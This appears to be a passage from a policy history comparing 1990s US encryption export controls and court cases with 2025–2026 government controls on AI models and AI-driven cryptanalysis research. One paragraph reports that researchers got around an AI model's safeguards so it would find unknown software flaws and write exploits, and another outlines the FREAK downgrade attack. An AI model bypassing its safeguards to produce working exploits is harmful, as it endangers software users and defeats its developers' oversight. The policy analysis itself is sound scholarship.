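Most of these figures came from industry groups that wanted the controls lifted, and revenue at risk is not necessarily lost. Suppose a foreign company buys a German spreadsheet program because the American one has weak encryption. The loss could be the price of the whole program or only the small part that the encryption was worth. If the company never asked an American supplier for a quote, nobody would know whether it had based its choice on encryption or price. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but considered a few hundred million dollars a year a plausible minimum.

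Online shopping grew quickly under the controls, although they left customers less secure. Kehl and colleagues credit the end of the restrictions with helping to start the internet economy. Daniel Bernstein, who challenged the export rules in court, disputes this on his cr.yp.to blog. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while, by his account, 95 percent of secure web connections were limited to 512-bit RSA.

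### What the courts decided

Three Americans argued that the export rules violated the First Amendment by requiring permission to publish source code. The government replied that it was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas it expressed.

Bernstein sued in February 1995, when he was a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish a cipher he had designed. A federal district court in California held in 1996 that source code was protected speech. It later struck down the State Department's licensing rules and then the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. The dissenting judge thought most people used source code to protect their messages, not to express ideas.

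That ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the ruling. In January 2000 it returned the case to the original panel to consider the new export rules. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code online.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. A district court rejected his claim in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protected source code. It left the export rules in place, sent the case back to the district court, and said that national security might still justify regulation.

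Karn had less success with his disk. A district court in Washington dismissed his case in 1996, finding that the rules did not target the content of his speech and that it could not second-guess the president's foreign policy. The court later ordered a hearing on whether it was easier to produce a working cipher from the disk than from the book.

None of these cases produced a Supreme Court ruling. Two appeals courts treated source code as protected speech, but one withdrew its opinion and the other left open whether the government could restrict it. This limits what the cases can settle about AI model weights. It also means that popular accounts go too far in saying the courts established that "code is speech" and ended the export controls.

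### The rules of 2000

Vice-President Al Gore announced the main change on 16 September 1999, and the Commerce Department issued the rules on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review, or after 30 days if they had heard nothing. People who published source code openly only had to notify the department.

The government still prohibited exports to seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. Exporters also still needed a licence to sell many non-retail products to foreign governments, and equipment for protecting large communications networks could not count as retail. Those networks were the main targets of American signals intelligence, so the NSA kept some of the control it valued most.

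In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption export controls among its members and close trading partners. This would again have put American companies at a disadvantage, so in October the United States dropped most of the remaining licence requirements for EU members and eight other countries. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* records that in December the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country group that had replaced CoCom, removed its own 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption.

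### Why the government gave way

The spread of software made the controls less useful, but it does not explain why they ended in 1999. Anyone could download PGP from 1991 onward, yet in 1996 the National Research Council found that the controls were still delaying the use of encryption abroad. In December 1998, American negotiators persuaded the Wassenaar countries to start controlling mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. The administration is unlikely to have made that effort, or to have kept the restrictions on foreign governments in 2000, if it considered the controls futile.

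Pressure from industry and Congress fits the timing better. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which would have lifted most of the controls, had passed through five House committees and was heading for a vote when Gore made his announcement. Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. But two of the committees had rewritten the bill to allow strict controls. Its 258 co-sponsors were a majority of the House, but fewer than the 290 needed to override a veto if every member voted. Congress probably could not have forced the change. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a damaging fight and kept the power to tighten them again.

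The Bernstein case also gave the government a legal reason to relax the limits. The government had lost in May 1999, and the judges had refused to limit their ruling to source code because the rules for software, equipment and technical information were so closely connected. A Supreme Court defeat could have endangered the whole system. The new rules gave the government a reason to ask for reconsideration, and they were especially generous to people who, like Bernstein, wanted to publish source code. The risk of losing in court probably explains the source code exemption better than it explains the freedom to sell finished products, which mattered more to industry.

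Evidence about the intelligence agencies is harder to interpret. Diffie and Landau say that the agencies became less insistent on export limits during the 1990s because the government's proposals increasingly served the police, who wanted access to particular suspects' messages under court orders. The agencies wanted to collect foreign communications widely and secretly, and key recovery did little to help them do that. The military also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would have strong encryption only if companies could sell it abroad too.

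Foley says the NSA later turned from public lobbying to covert methods. Bernstein quotes a 2010 GCHQ presentation that describes a decade-long NSA effort to break widely used internet encryption. According to the presentation, "vast amounts" of encrypted data that the agencies had previously discarded had only just become readable. If so, the NSA could not read much of this traffic in 1999, and it may have expanded its effort because it was losing the export controls, rather than given up the controls because it already had another way to read encrypted data. Bernstein adds that the NSA had been attacking commercial ciphers by other means long before 2000.

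Politics therefore best explains when the government abandoned the limits. The internet's growth explains why so many companies and voters had come to care about encryption, and why each further year of controls would have done more harm and protected less.

### FREAK and Logjam

After 2000, companies no longer needed to make weak "export-grade" versions, but many browsers and web servers still contained the old code. A browser and a server start a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher that both support. In March 2015, researchers announced FREAK, an attack that used this step to bring back the 512-bit limit.

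1. The browser contacts a website and asks for strong encryption.
2. An attacker who controls part of the connection changes the request to ask for export-grade RSA.
3. If the website still supports it, the site replies with a 512-bit key. A vulnerable browser accepts the key, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the key, which by 2015 took a few hours, and can then read passwords and other private information sent under it.

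The flaw affected Android and Apple devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions. In May 2015 researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key. It tricked both sides into using export-grade numbers that an attacker could break. Kehl and colleagues blame both weaknesses on the decision to split encryption into domestic and export grades. Software makers share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old code.

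## Export and research controls applied to AI, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, 25 years after it allowed the export of most encryption software, the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the most heavily trained AI models. It withdrew the rule four months later. In June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners everywhere access to two of its models. That autumn, according to unnamed sources, the NSA asked Anthropic and other AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in cryptography.

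### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The AI diffusion rule dealt mostly with computer chips, but it also covered model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model. A developer sets the weights through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust them to improve the model's answers. A toy model might estimate the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area in square metres by 3,000 and adding 20,000 for each room. Its weights are 3,000 and 20,000, and anyone who knows them can use the model.

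Language models, which answer questions in ordinary text, have billions of weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

The department generally required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 116 days. The rule exempted weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, so a company might need a licence to copy secret weights to a data centre abroad but not to publish them.

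Like the 40-bit limit on encryption exports, the threshold was a number that officials could check without judging what each product could do. Such numbers go out of date. The encryption limit became in effect stricter, because faster computers made 40-bit encryption steadily less useful to the people allowed to buy it. A fixed AI threshold would have become more lenient and let increasingly powerful models through, since better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

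The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. It chose not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, signed a letter to Anthropic about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models or transfer them to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States, even those it employed.

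Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one firm that it needs a licence for something that may not require one under the published rules. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about sales to particular Chinese customers, but no earlier letter had covered every foreign national everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that is-informed letters often come before broader public restrictions.

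The secrecy orders of the 1970s are the closest precedent because they also bound a single recipient without a public explanation. However, they stopped inventors from disclosing an idea rather than stopping a company from serving its existing customers.

Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users, including Americans, saying it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. Suppose three of the 200 employees who use Fable 5 at a Chicago law firm are Canadian. Anthropic may know the firm's name, its payment details and where its computers are, but none of these shows an employee's nationality. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of everyone who used the models through its customers.

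The Commerce Department did not at first publish the letter or its reasons. According to press reports, another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. A user who bypassed them could reportedly have the models find unknown flaws in software and write working programs to exploit them. Anthropic agreed that the government was concerned about a method of bypassing its safeguards, but said that the particular weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

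If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order did little to keep the capability from foreigners, who could turn to a competitor. But two models can share a weakness in their safeguards and still differ greatly in what they can do once a user bypasses those safeguards. Without the test results, outsiders could not tell which side had the better case. Just Security reports speculation that the order had another motive, because the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

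### Hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could switch the models off because its customers had never received the weights. Customers sent requests over the internet to computers that ran the models under Anthropic's control and returned text. When Anthropic stopped responding to requests, customers still had the text they had already received, but they had no copy of the models to run themselves.

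Anthropic would not have had this option if it had published the model's weights. People who had downloaded them could have kept running the model and passed copies to others, much as PGP spread after its release in 1991. An order to Anthropic would not have removed those copies. Nor could the company have repaired their safeguards, since users can ignore a new version or retrain the old one until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

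Customers can still learn about a hosted model from its answers. If the toy price model gives 190,000 for a flat of 50 square metres with two rooms and 210,000 for one of the same size with three, a customer can work out that a room adds 20,000. Two rooms therefore account for 40,000 of the first price, and dividing the remaining 150,000 by 50 gives the second weight, 3,000. Nobody can recover billions of weights this easily, but a rival can collect many answers from a large model and train its own model to imitate them. Shutting down the hosted model would prevent further collection but would not remove what the rival already has.

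### Trusted partners and the end of the order

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter gave no exemption for Fable 5.

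This arrangement resembled the special treatment of banks in the 1990s, when officials allowed strong encryption for users whose identity and purpose they knew. But banks qualified under a general rule, while the government approved Anthropic's partners for a single model.

Another AI developer accepted similar limits without being ordered to. It had shown the government its next models before release and, at the government's request, offered them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation of this kind. From the letter to Anthropic ten days later, companies could see what the government might do if it was not satisfied with their cooperation.

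The order on Anthropic ended on 30 June, after 18 days.

### Remote use as an export

In the letter, the Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its own regulations let it require a licence for an item that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found that both powers were poorly suited to the order.

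One problem was whether a model counts as "technology", which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Missile plans are technology because a manufacturer needs them to build the missile. The department did not say what item Fable 5 was needed for. It might have answered that the model helps people produce hacking tools, but people also write such tools without it. The regulations list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters could not have had language models like Fable 5 in mind.

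The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. If an engineer in Toronto asked a model in Virginia to check a computer program, that would count as an export even though the model's weights stayed in Virginia. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies had planned their business around those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June 2026.

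Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the department power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that the department lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a pending bill reflects what its sponsors think the law needs, and legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm a disputed power.

The best argument for the department is that remote use could defeat the purpose of export control, since a foreign spy looking for flaws in American software may not care where the weights are as long as the model can find them. The old rule that treated showing technical data to a foreigner as an export offers less support, because a visitor who has seen the plans of a cipher machine can build one, while a user of Fable 5 gets only its answers and not the ability to build another Fable 5. This favours a narrower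 rule that covers dangerous answers, such as working attack programs, instead of all use of the model. Mayer Brown thinks the department may have had something like this in mind.

The rule on military intelligence was an even weaker basis for an order of this breadth, because it names particular countries, while the order applied equally to a Russian officer and a Canadian lawyer. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

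Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded the powers Congress had given it. The case became less urgent when the order ended, but the department's theory could still affect other companies. If remote use is an export, an American firm might need licences for foreign customers of any AI service, and for the foreign engineers who maintain it.

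If the government published a rule, companies would at least know which restrictions applied to them. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use an existing temporary category for items not yet on its regular control list. Officials would first have to decide which abilities make a model dangerous and define them precisely enough for developers to test for them.

### Model weights and free speech

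A company could also challenge controls on its weights under the First Amendment, as Daniel Bernstein did for source code in the 1990s. The argument would be strongest for a developer who wanted to publish weights. In 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel distinguished between giving a lecture and giving commercial help to a foreign firm, and selling access to a model is closer to commercial help.

One argument for treating published weights as protected speech is that researchers release them partly so that others can study how a model works, repeat an experiment or look for faults. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and a researcher could say much the same about weights. A licence requirement would also make researchers ask permission before publishing. In 1999, judges objected to officials' wide discretion and lack of firm deadlines, and they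 would probably have objected more strongly to a private letter with no published standard.

The main difficulty is that nobody writes weights or reads them as text. A programmer can follow a cipher's method by reading its source code, but can learn almost nothing from a list of billions of numbers until a computer runs or analyses it. The dissenting judge in Bernstein's case saw source code mainly as a tool, and that view fits weights even better, since most people download them to use the model.

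Large AI models are also too big to print as books. MIT Press printed PGP as a book, which blurred the line between a program and a publication and showed that the law was treating two forms of the same text differently. At a thousand numbers to a page, a model with 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages, so no publisher could use print to make the same point about it.

Even if model weights are protected speech, the government might still be able to restrict them, since the Sixth Circuit said that national security might justify regulating source code. A court would have to weigh the danger against the breadth of the restriction. The government could more easily defend a ban on publishing one model that had produced working attacks in tests than a rule covering all large models. Whether or not the weights are speech, people may have a separate claim to the text a model writes,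 which they can read and discuss like any other text.

### The weaknesses found in 2026

Anthropic at first published its models' cryptographic discoveries openly. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing messages that is meant to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a version with fewer rounds of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

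The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, thought the timing was excellent. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break RSA and related methods, so engineers were moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve quickly. An error is much easier to correct before everyone has switched than after. Green said the exception would be if AI defeated all the candidate problems, or if secure public-key cryptography is impossible in principle.

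Anthropic and OpenAI treated their later discoveries differently. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. Such a weakness affects every product that uses the method, unlike a programming error, which affects one product and can be corrected by its maker.

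The companies said they had promptly told the government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, describe the attacks or give exact dates. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's issued post-quantum standards. They also said the findings were separate from Anthropic's recently published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum methods.

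The government had already confirmed part of this on 2 December, when the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call for faster upgrades.

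These announcements alarmed people who could not judge the danger without the details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that the price of bitcoin fell sharply. An unnamed official told reporters that people did not need to hoard food. On the day of the NSA's announcement, the agency and two other government bodies had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

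### The reported request to pause

None of the official announcements mentioned a pause in research. On 3 December the *New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop work on cryptography. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The request most closely resembles the NSA's 1980 offer to take over funding of Leonard Adleman's research, which would also have put a sensitive subject under the agency's supervision.

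Three days later, Reuters published a fuller account from two unnamed sources, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said that Google had also paused and had nearly halted its cryptography research in November. One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA had shown the companies three proposed rules.

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The makers of the NSA's sealed encryption modules needed clearances in the 1980s, but they were handling the agency's secrets and not their own discoveries.
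- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. The government similarly made software companies prevent users from lengthening their 40-bit keys in the 1990s.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking result. This resembles the voluntary prepublication review of the 1980s, except that the agency was considering making it a requirement.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

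VandeHei (2026) gave a similar account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming sources. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He reported that the administration had asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

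On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies who were targeting their technology and staff. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) describes the statement as an apparent response to the reports of a pause and of new restrictions. The denial is broad, but it does not rule out a pause limited to codebreaking, which would not slow most AI development.

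| Subject | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography in use and told the government | With enough computing power, the companies might be able to break encryption |
| Pause | The NSA says it is not slowing technology down | The NSA asked for a pause, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stopped work |
| Further research | Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings | The NSA wants a small team that coordinates with it |
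| Rules | No announcement | Clearances, limits on customers and a first look for the NSA |

The reports of the request are fairly credible because they came from several news organisations, although these may have shared some sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the request on the record. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he said that codebreaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government had correctly decided that it should determine how such work was done and who saw the results. His description of a decision strongly suggests that officials did more than ask the companies for information, but he did not say that the NSA had requested a pause.

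### Arguments over restricting the research

Altman regards encryption as a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. There is a strong case for keeping the particular findings secret, because banks, hospitals and governments still use the affected methods, and a published attack would help anyone who had stored their encrypted messages. AI companies might also be easier to steal from than the NSA, since they are largely responsible for their own security. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted much of this argument, as they withheld their methods and added safeguards to stop customers from using their models to develop new attacks.

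The companies were less willing to accept that research should slow down. Their joint statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. She argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that testing ciphers makes cryptography stronger, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies added that they test their models before release partly to give defenders time to act. Without testing, they might also release a model without knowing that it could break a widely used cipher.

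Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. GCHQ's experience with public-key cryptography supports his claim in the long run, but GCHQ kept its lead on the idea for almost seven years. A much shorter lead might be enough for defenders to replace the weak methods.

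Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, so a pause that began in October 2026 would have to last up to nine months to cover that work. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese company could repeat the discoveries as soon as its models caught up, the American lead would end during the pause, long before the systems were safe. This rough comparison may be too pessimistic, because a company with an equally good model still has to look in the right place and may need a great deal of computing power.

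Many other systems will take longer to change. The NSA warned that some equipment has built-in cryptography that owners can't easily update, so they may have to replace the hardware. Secrecy therefore can't last until everyone has switched. Switching also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already stored, because those are still encrypted with the old method.

The NSA may want to see new attacks first so that it can use them to read foreign messages, though none of the published reports offers evidence that it has done so. The NSA's public call for a rapid change of methods counts somewhat against this suspicion, because an agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had reason to keep quiet.

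In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute, Castro (2026) cites the Clipper chip and Dual_EC_DRBG as past grounds for the suspicion. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for producing the random numbers that ciphers use as keys. Someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence on the NIST standard that contained the method. NIST withdrew the method, and the affair damaged trust in the government's advice on cryptography. Both agencies needed that trust in December 2026, when the NSA was urging everyone to adopt NIST's new standards quickly. Outside researchers who are free to attack those standards can give users a reason to rely on them that does not depend on the NSA's word.

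Clearances would also be a problem for the companies, which employ cryptographers from many countries and would have to seek exemptions or give the most important work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign researchers might lose the right to read their own results if those results were classified.

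## What the cryptography case has been taken to show about controlling technology

Critics of technology controls often cite the history of cryptography as a warning. In 2026, Castro cited the Clipper chip when arguing against restrictions on AI encryption research. But the NSA read a great many foreign messages while the controls lasted, so the same history can also support controls. People have drawn four main lessons from it: governments cannot contain knowledge, a control can be worth having even if it eventually fails, private bargains achieve more than laws, and weakening products for foreigners makes people at home less safe.

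### A model of states, firms and researchers

Leung looked for a pattern that would hold across technologies with a wide range of uses, great economic value and a substantial effect on national security. She chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography from seven candidates, and studied all three in the United States. She left out nuclear technology, which she rated low for its range of uses.

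In her model, the state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from danger, firms want profit, and researchers want to do research. Research money, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern help or hinder them. Two groups cooperate when their aims agree and one has what the other lacks. They clash when their aims differ and at least one can hinder the other. For example, an army that cannot design modern chips buys them from a firm that can, and both gain. If the firm then wants to sell the same chips to a rival country, the state can use export law to stop it.

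Leung expected these relationships to change over three phases. First, the state pays for research whose uses are still uncertain. Firms then take over the funding and sell their products worldwide. Finally, a few firms dominate the market, and the state begins to regulate more heavily, often after an accident or attack frightens the public. Leung dated the first two phases of cryptography to 1970–1980 and 1981–1990. She found that cryptography went through the last phase twice, in the disputes of the 1990s and again after 2001.

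The table gives her seven predictions about relationships and her findings. "No" means that she considered the relationship irrelevant in that case.

| Prediction as the technology matures | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state depends more on firms' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state does more to stop firms from spreading technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
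| Firms face more public anger for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
| State support matters less to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state does more to stop researchers from spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firms' support matters more to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | No | Yes | No |

Sixteen of the 21 entries match the model, including six of the seven for cryptography. This is weaker support than it seems, because Leung built the model from earlier literature and her own intuition, then refined it while studying the same three cases. Some of the predictions would also hold for many ordinary industries, since firms usually pay for more of the research once a product sells.

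The entry on researchers is doubtful for cryptography. By Leung's own account, the NSA turned its attention to firms in the 1980s and left researchers largely unmonitored. The conflict returned in the 1990s with the Zimmermann and Bernstein cases, so it did not grow steadily. Her chapter also repeats some popular errors. She writes that IBM cut the DES key by more than half at the NSA's insistence, but IBM had made most of that cut itself. She also writes that Bernstein won his appeal, without mentioning that the court withdrew the ruling. These errors exaggerate both the government's heavy-handedness and its defeat.

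Her predictions about AI are a fairer test, because she made them in 2019. She expected the government to try export controls, to have limited success controlling software, and to meet opposition from firms and researchers. She also expected legal limits on researchers, including mild ones such as prepublication review. The government has since tried to control model weights and, in June 2026, ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has also considered requiring that it see important codebreaking results first. Her prediction about export controls was fairly safe, because the Commerce Department had announced in November 2018 that it was considering them for AI, but her prediction about prepublication review was bolder.

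### Keeping knowledge from spreading

A single discovery or leak is enough to end a government's attempt to keep an idea secret. GCHQ hid public-key cryptography, but researchers at Stanford and MIT found it anyway. IBM and the NSA hid differential cryptanalysis until Biham and Shamir published it. Leung adds the case of Ralph Merkle, Hellman's former student, who wrote a paper on faster methods of encryption while working at Xerox. The NSA demanded that Xerox suppress the paper, and Xerox complied. A reviewer who objected then leaked it on the internet, and the NSA withdrew its demand.

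By 2000, foreign expertise was so good that the American government chose a Belgian team's cipher to replace DES. Leung also cites a 2016 survey that found 865 encryption products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The survey found no detectable difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation study, Vermeer (2024) calls the American attempt to control encryption a cautionary tale. He compares encryption with three other technologies whose histories people have used as a guide to governing AI.

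| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk to safety or security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive or difficult to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer argues that physical things are much easier to control than information. After 1945, some American officials thought they could keep the atomic bomb to themselves, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Later efforts to limit its spread concentrated on uranium and plutonium, weapons tests and missiles, which inspectors can count or detect. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens could have built or acquired them, but only ten have ever had them, and one of those, South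 Africa, dismantled its own. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

His answer of "No" on whether there are physical things to control fits the encryption software of the 1990s better than the cipher machines of the 1960s. His view that genetic engineering has no military use depends on a definition that leaves out biological weapons. Leung, who included them, rated biotechnology high for its effect on security.

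The main objection to the claim that controls on knowledge fail is that such controls can still cause long delays. GCHQ kept its lead on the idea of public-key cryptography for almost seven years, and IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of print for about 16 years. Turning published knowledge into a good product also takes time, as the badly made encryption programs of the 1990s showed.

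### Intelligence gained before the controls failed

One view is that the end of most export limits in 2000 is little evidence of whether they had been worthwhile, because a codebreaking agency benefits from a weak cipher for as long as someone uses it. The NSA, for example, read the Egyptian president's messages during the Camp David talks of 1978, and any better encryption Egypt bought later could not make those messages secret again.

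Controls on weapons are different because they aim to prevent a disaster. A hostile country that gets nuclear weapons after a 20-year delay is as dangerous as it would have been without the delay, unless other countries have used the time to prepare.

The value of a control can also change while it is in force. Suppose a control lets an agency read 1,000 important messages a year for 25 years, and costs companies nothing until the last five years, when it costs them $100 million a year. In the first 20 years, the agency reads 20,000 messages at no cost to companies. In the last five, it reads 5,000 messages at a cost to companies of $500 million, or $100,000 per message. A government might reasonably conclude that the control was worth having for the first 20 years but not for the last five.

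Any verdict therefore depends on what the government was trying to achieve. Allen and Chan proposed three goals for AI policy in the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017): preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk. They drew lessons from American policy on nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Their cyber case covers much more than encryption, including attacks on computer networks, so their assessment of it is not a verdict on the export limits.

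Measured against the three goals, the controls on cryptography had mixed results. American firms still had about half the world market for encryption products in the 1990s, by Leung's figures, but the controls clearly held back peaceful and commercial use. No known catastrophe followed when strong encryption spread, so it is hard to say what risk the controls had reduced. None of the three goals directly covers foreign intelligence, the main reason for the controls, so an NSA director would probably rate the policy higher than someone who judged it by these goals.

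The evidence is the weakest part of the intelligence argument. The agencies compiled most of the figures themselves, while the harm fell on companies, on customers with poor protection and on people living under the governments whose messages the agencies read. Being able to read a high share of messages also doesn't prove that American leaders made better decisions. Much of the intelligence came from Crypto AG, and that part cannot justify the secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai or the 40-bit limit on browsers.

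The argument applies only partly to AI. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, it was apparently trying to keep a capability from foreigners, not to read their messages. The delay from such a restriction is useful mainly if defenders repair their systems before others develop the same capability.

### Private bargains and standards

The government's formal powers over private cryptography often failed when someone challenged them. The agency that preceded the NSA withdrew its secrecy order on Hagelin's patent after six months, and Congress ignored the proposed Cryptologic Information Protection Act. By contrast, the NSA agreed with IBM on a 56-bit key before the public could comment, and the CIA's contract with Hagelin led to an operation that lasted decades. Private agreements could cover foreign companies and left no published rule for anyone to challenge in court.

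Leung describes a later example. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had a $10 million agreement with the company RSA to make a weak random-number generator the default in its products. Customers who kept the default would have had no reason to suspect that a government had influenced it.

However, private bargains relied partly on the law, which gave the government more to bargain with. Without the licensing law, Crypto AG could not have told Chile that the company's American competitor would be refused an export licence. In the 1990s, officials offered easier exports to companies that agreed to key recovery.

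Secret influence also backfires once people discover it. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out a possible back door in the random-number method in 2007, six years before Edward Snowden's leaks confirmed the NSA's role. According to Leung, Cisco and Verizon reported financial losses after the leaks because foreign customers no longer trusted them. The exposure of the NSA's methods also gave companies a reason to adopt more of the encryption that the agency had been trying to get around. Google encrypted the traffic between its data centres, and in 2014 Apple began encrypting its phones by default.

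Vermeer credits the early success of encryption policy to the open talks that the NSA held with universities from 1979, and blames the later conflict on officials who stopped consulting the private sector. The talks did reduce hostility, but they produced only a voluntary review of research papers. Licences governed product exports throughout that period, and companies had no say in the licensing. So the case supports Vermeer's advice to seek agreement with researchers better than it supports his claim that agreement explains why the product controls succeeded.

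### Weak products abroad and security at home

Americans and foreigners often use the same products, so a flaw meant for one group can harm the other. The FREAK and Logjam attacks of 2015 exploited code that companies had written to satisfy the old export limits. Vermeer adds that in 2023 researchers found vulnerabilities in TETRA, a radio standard used by public safety organisations in several countries, and linked them to the same practice of allowing weak export versions. He also argues that the export rules slowed the use of encryption inside the United States and so weakened its computer security.

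Even a weak encryption product that no American uses can cause harm. The NSA helped Philips supply Turkey, a NATO member, with cipher machines whose messages friendly agencies could read. If Soviet codebreakers had found the same weakness, they could have read whatever Turkish diplomats wrote about NATO. There is no public evidence that they found it, but the NSA could not be certain that only friendly agencies would.

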